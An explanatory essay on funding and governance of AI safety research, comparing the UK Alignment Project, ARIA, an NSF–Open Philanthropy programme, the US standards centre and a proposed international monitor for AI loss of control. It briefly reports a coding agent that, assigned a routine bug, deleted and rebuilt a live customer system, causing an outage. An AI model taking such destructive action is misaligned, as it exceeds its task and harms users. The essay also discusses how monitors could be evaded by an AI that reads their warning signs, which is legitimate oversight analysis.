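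The Alignment Project came five months after the change, and its total funding is more than five times the Challenge Fund's. The application guidance mentions risks to "our collective security", but the research question is how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or from attempting them at all. So the institute kept loss of human control as a research subject. Comparing the two totals overstates the government's own interest in that subject, because companies and donors supplied part of the Alignment Project's money.

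A civil department can still push researchers towards defence. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, to concentrate on defence and security, and said that its long-term funding could be reviewed. The Independent reported that staff feared losing £100 million and had complained to regulators that the institute might collapse. Its chief executive then announced that she was leaving, and the institute promised to do more work on defence and national security. The AI Security Institute is part of the same department Kyle ran, so a minister there could give its researchers a similar instruction without moving any money into the defence budget.

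### Three other designs

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Open Philanthropy opened a joint $20 million programme on safe learning-enabled systems, which learn from data and have to remain safe in conditions they were not trained for. The NSF judged proposals through its usual peer review and offered grants of up to $800,000 for up to three years. The funders steered the research agenda openly, by stating in the call for proposals that they would not fund research that improved safety only as a side effect of better general performance.

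The donor got expert reviewers without having to recruit them, and the NSF got extra money for a neglected subject. As with other NSF grants, the winners were free to publish, and the agency might end a grant early. The reviewers may have been better at judging computer science than at judging whether a project would make a catastrophe less likely.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is modelled on DARPA but has no military task. It hires programme directors for a few years and lets them choose ambitious projects with little committee review. One of its programmes, the £59 million Safeguarded AI, funds work on mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a particular use. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists experts in category theory, a field whose members debated military funding in 2021, so mathematicians in that field can now get money for applied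 work from a civil agency.

A single director can support an idea that a panel would mark down for its novelty, but the programme then depends on that person's judgement, which can change quickly. David Dalrymple, the director who set up Safeguarded AI, had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 40 to 50 percent. In January 2026 he lowered it to between 5 and 8 percent, even if nobody made further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. It is good for a research director to respond to evidence, but a drop that large could make the same project look urgent one year and optional the next.

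Parliament gave ARIA unusual protection by barring ministers from dissolving it for its first ten years, though they still decide its budget and can give it directions on national security grounds. The agency is also exempt from Britain's freedom of information law, which makes it quicker to run and harder for the public to examine, much like a private foundation.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the civil standards agency NIST, has publicly funded staff but relies on AI companies to voluntarily give it access to the models it tests. In fiscal year 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, about a quarter of what the Pentagon has announced for AI Forge. A centre that small would struggle to test powerful models without the companies' cooperation, which gives the companies some influence over it.

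It has also had unstable leadership. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that its head, Chris Fall, left in July without a public explanation after three months in the job.

The Great American AI Act, a draft law in Congress, would strengthen and fund the centre. Its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, combined this with something the industry has long wanted, a rule that would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft because of that rule, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, thought it would probably have failed anyway. The groups may be right that a better deal will come, but until then the centre has to manage without the money.

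| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who may publish | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Institute staff make the shortlist; a panel and a board decide | Settled case by case | The contributors, or ministers through the institute's budget |
| NSF and Open Philanthropy | NSF reviewers and officials | The researchers | The NSF at any time; the donor by not renewing |
| ARIA | A programme director | Depends on the award | ARIA, or ministers through its budget |
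| US centre | Government officials | Government officials | Congress and the administration |

### A proposed monitor for loss of control

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international organisation that would watch for AI systems escaping human control. It would rely mainly on open sources, such as chatbot conversations that users have posted online and public records of internet connections. The paper draws on 14 interviews with specialists in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation.

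The monitor should also detect small failures, such as a December 2025 incident that the paper describes. An Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided to delete and rebuild the system customers were using, causing a 13-hour outage.

Such an organisation would have to be willing to embarrass both AI companies and governments. Bollinger and colleagues therefore want philanthropists to provide most of its first $50 million, spread over two to three years. Governments would contribute through international bodies, because a single government might want the monitor to look only at foreign rivals. The rules for money would include:

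- a maximum share for any one funder and for any one region, with someone able to enforce it;
- the same caution about company money that arrives through another foundation as about money that comes directly;
- written agreements to stop companies that lend computers or staff from influencing the findings.

The paper accepts the common criticisms of donors and adds that most AI safety donors are American or British, so an organisation they fund will tend to see risks as they do. The limits on each region's share of funding are meant to prevent this, although a government can also influence how money from elsewhere is used.

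The rule about indirect company money is hard to apply because funders connected with early investors in Anthropic, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for more than three-quarters of the AI safety money expected this year. A monitor that refused both would be left with donors who give about $400 million a year, some of whom probably hold AI shares too. The monitor would need $17 million to $25 million a year, roughly 5 percent of what those donors give, so a strict rule seems affordable. A looser rule allowing investors' personal fortunes but not company money would be easier to meet but would leave more doubt about the monitor's independence.

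The monitor's largest problem would be getting evidence, and money would not solve it. Much of the best evidence is in the private records of cloud providers and AI companies, which the monitor would have no legal power to demand. It would also have to keep some of its methods secret. Bollinger and colleagues propose publishing the general approach but sharing detailed warning signs only with a restricted group, because an AI system that could read them might learn to avoid detection. That is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy would leave fewer people able to find the monitor's mistakes.

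### What each safeguard can do

The safeguards in these designs answer different weaknesses, and each leaves something unsolved.

| Safeguard | Weakness it answers | Weakness it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent panel | A funder picks its favourites | The funder may set the topics, appoint the panel or control the shortlist |
| Contributors accept a fixed ranking | A company avoids research it dislikes | The company can refuse to pay next time |
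| Written right to publish | A funder blocks an unwelcome result | Researchers may fear for their next grant, and a few results are dangerous |
| Cap on any funder's share | One donor's taste or bad year decides everything | Donors may think alike or own the same shares |
| Endowment | A funder stops paying | The money is hard to move if the work turns out badly |

A right to publish adds little to a project's cost and works best when the researcher has it in writing before the project starts. The contract could give the funder 30 days to point out security problems and send any dispute to a reviewer whom neither side employs. After that, the researcher would be free to publish. Under "case by case" rules like those of the Alignment Project, the researcher has to negotiate when the funder may already know the results.

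Caps on each funder's share are more awkward. If no funder may provide more than 20 percent of a budget, an organisation needs at least five funders. Suppose it has five, who each give $4 million. If one leaves, the other four each provide 25 percent and break the rule, even though their contributions haven't changed. The organisation would have to find a replacement quickly or shrink until it found one. To avoid this, it should either start with more than five funders or measure the shares over several years.

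A strict cap would also greatly reduce the field's funding. Funders other than Coefficient expect to give about $852 million for AI safety this year. If every recipient refused to take more than a fifth of its income from Coefficient, the foundation could give at most $213 million of its expected $1 billion. Independence would hardly justify that loss in ordinary research, where a second funder can often correct the first one's mistakes. A cap is easier to justify for the few organisations that test AI companies or monitor their systems, since their results are worth little if nobody trusts them.

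An endowment gives the most protection against a funder who wants to stop. If the endowment earns 4 percent a year after inflation, an organisation that spends $20 million a year needs $500 million to run indefinitely. The same sum would cover 25 years of that spending without being invested. The trustees of a permanent endowment would also have little reason to listen to critics, and if they invested heavily in AI companies, they would bring back the conflict of interest that the endowment was meant to remove.

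A donor could instead provide enough for ten years, which would take about $162 million at the same rate of return, almost exactly what Coefficient gave Resolution. The organisation could publish unwelcome findings for a decade without worrying about its next grant, and would then have to persuade new funders that it deserved to continue.
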